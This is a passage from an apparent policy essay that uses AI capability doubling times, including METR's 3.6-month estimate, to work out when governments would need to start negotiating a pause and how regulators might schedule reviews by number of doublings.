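**When to commit to a pause.** Suppose governments want to stop the development of more capable AI before it reaches a dangerous level six doublings away, and need a year to negotiate. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, AI reaches that level in 21.6 months, so talks must start within 9.6 months, when AI is at about a tenth of the dangerous level. If each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before, talks must start within 4.9 months, at about a twenty-fifth of that level. If governments wait 9.6 months in this second case, they will finish nearly five months too late. Starting early also has drawbacks, because the evidence of danger is weaker and an agreement may be harder to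 reach.

With a constant doubling time, a six-month response always spans the same number of doublings. Under the 10% rule, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months if the first takes 3.6 months. The first 18 months contain 6.6 doublings, the next 9 months another 6.6, and the next 4.5 months 6.6 more. An agency that needs six months to respond could respond three times in the first period but not once in the third. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. If that happened, a two-year process that started now would finish too late, and only existing powers and plans would help.

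**Whether the acceleration will stop.** The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months doesn't clearly show a slowdown yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that no feedback loop can accelerate forever, but they think one could raise effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, by another factor of a million within a decade. That is 20 doublings, which would take six years at the tenfold yearly growth they estimate for recent progress, so an eventual limit offers little reassurance to someone planning for the next two years.

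If growth slows, R/T becomes an overestimate, and rules designed for a 3.6-month doubling time would make companies and regulators repeat their work too often. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by scheduling reviews after a set number of doublings instead of a set number of years. Reviews held every three doublings would be 21 months apart at the old pace and 11 at the new one, and the gap would lengthen again if progress slowed. This method needs a measure that still works after three doublings, and METR's January tasks did not provide one.
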